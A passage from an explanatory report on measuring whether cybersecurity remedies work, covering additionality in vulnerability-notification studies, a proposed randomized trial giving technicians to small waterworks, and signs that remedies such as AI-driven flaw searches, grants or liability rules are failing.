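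The quality of a fix matters as well as its speed. Suppose 1,000 possible attacks fall into 100 equal families, and each test tries one attack at random. Majumdar and Chavan's formula gives about 7,500 tests to cover everything if defenders fix only the attacks that the tests find, and about 520 if they fix the whole family each time. Counting patches would make the slower method look better because it produces ten times as many.

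### What would have happened anyway

Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the funding or rule. In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 warnings to organizations whose devices had flaws that ransomware gangs use, according to The Record's *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot*. Recipients patched or otherwise protected their devices in 852 cases, or 49 percent (ExecutiveGov, 2024). That count alone doesn't measure additionality, because some recipients might have acted without a warning.

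A German trial had almost the same success rate and included a comparison group. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports that 48.9 percent of website owners who received a warning fixed their sites within a month, compared with 4.3 percent of those who received none. The warnings therefore caused most of the repairs. Letters worked better than emails, with repair rates of 59 and 40 percent respectively. Sending 500 letters cost about €400, or roughly €4 for each additional repair compared with email.

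Warnings add less when a flaw is already in the news. After the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, researchers randomly split the network operators they planned to warn into two groups and emailed one group nine days before the other. After eight days, 39.5 percent of the first group had begun patching, compared with 26.8 percent of the group not yet warned, so the warning added about 13 percentage points.

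The Heartbleed study used a staggered rollout, in which everyone gets help but in random order. The waiting group gets no help until the evaluator has measured the result. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) explains that companies warned early might have contacted business partners in the other group, making the two groups harder to compare.

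Funders of open-source software often can't choose projects at random, but they can compare funded projects with similar unfunded ones. Suppose the share of flaws fixed within 90 days rises from 30 to 60 percent in the funded projects and from 35 to 50 percent in the others. If both groups would have improved equally without the funding, it added about 15 percentage points. Projects that apply for money may be better organized, so it is fairer to compare applicants that barely qualified with those that barely missed out.

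Comparisons between different kinds of code owners are less useful. Anthropic's customers used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, far more than open-source maintainers had patched by then, but the company attributes much of the difference to customers fixing their own code. Timing also matters, because VulnCheck found several entries in Anthropic's ledger where a patch seems to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw, in which case the report can't have caused the fix.

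Funders should also set their targets in advance. If a program has no effect but its funder checks ten unrelated measures, each with a 5 percent chance of looking good by luck, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends registering one main outcome before the study begins.

### A trial among small waterworks

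A state could test whether small waterworks need technicians as well as AI. It would recruit 300 plants and use an AI model to find the five most dangerous flaws at each. Every plant would receive its list on the first day, since withholding it for months would be hard to defend. Half the plants would also get up to 40 hours of a technician's time immediately, and the rest would get the same help after six months.

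The trial would measure the share of plants that have removed all five flaws after 90 days. Testers who don't know which plants had a technician would check the repairs. If technicians raised that share from 40 to 60 percent, a trial of 300 plants would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, even if plants with the same contractor had somewhat similar results.

The state should count every plant it offered a technician, including those that refused. Researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. Suppose 100 of the 150 plants accept a technician and 50 refuse, and all five flaws are removed at 80 of the plants that accept and 10 of those that refuse. The state should report a result of 90 out of 150, or 60 percent. Reporting the 80 percent among plants that accepted would give technicians credit for the fact that better-run plants were more willing to accept them.

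At $75 an hour, the 100 visits would cost $300,000. The visited group would have 30 more fully repaired plants than the comparison group, at a cost of $10,000 per additional plant. If a full repair lowers the yearly chance of a $2 million outage by one percentage point, it saves $20,000 a year on average. The trial wouldn't test that assumption, but the state could hire testers to attack some plants from each group and see how far they get.

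The main threat to the trial's validity is that help given to one group may also benefit the other. A contractor who learns to fix a controller at one plant may use the same fix at another, so the state should put all plants with the same contractor in the same group. A manufacturer's update could still reach both groups and make technicians look less useful than they are.

Plants waiting for their free technician could cause the opposite error by postponing repairs until then. To avoid this, the state could announce the second round only after measuring the outcome. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) warns more generally that people may change their behavior when they learn they are in an experiment.

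### Signs of failure and what to change

| Remedy | Sign of failure | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Donated AI searches | Findings pile up unrepaired, as at cURL | Slow the searches and pay people to check reports and write patches |
| Subsidized tools | Most recipients rarely use them | Pay for a managed service or for staff time |
| Liability | Companies rewrite contracts or buy insurance but take no new precautions | Limit waivers, or require specific precautions |
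| Mandatory standards | Compliance rises, but test attacks succeed as often as before | Replace paperwork with tests, and drop requirements that don't help |
| Grants | Recipients cut their own security budgets by the amount of the grant | Pay only for work beyond what they already fund |
| Advance purchase | No capable company invests, or nobody uses the finished product | Make the promise harder to cancel, or revise the specification with users |
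| Priority access | Attackers get a similar model while most exposed systems remain unrepaired | Give access to suppliers that can fix many systems, and fund installation |

Funders should decide in advance what would count as failure. A software foundation might agree to pause AI searches whenever more than half the reports have gone unanswered for 60 days. Without such a rule, a donor whose publicity depends on the number of findings has a reason to keep sending them.

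The same sign can also have different causes. A waterworks may leave a tool unused because nobody has time to learn it, because it doesn't work with old controllers, or because the plant has already fixed everything the tool could find. More staff time would solve only the first problem. The second requires a different product, and in the third case the licence should go to another plant.

A rise in reported breaches after a new rule is the hardest sign to interpret, but test attacks can help. If testers break into compliant plants as easily as before, the rule isn't working. If they break in less often while reported breaches rise, better detection is a likely explanation, and the regulator should keep the rule while it investigates.
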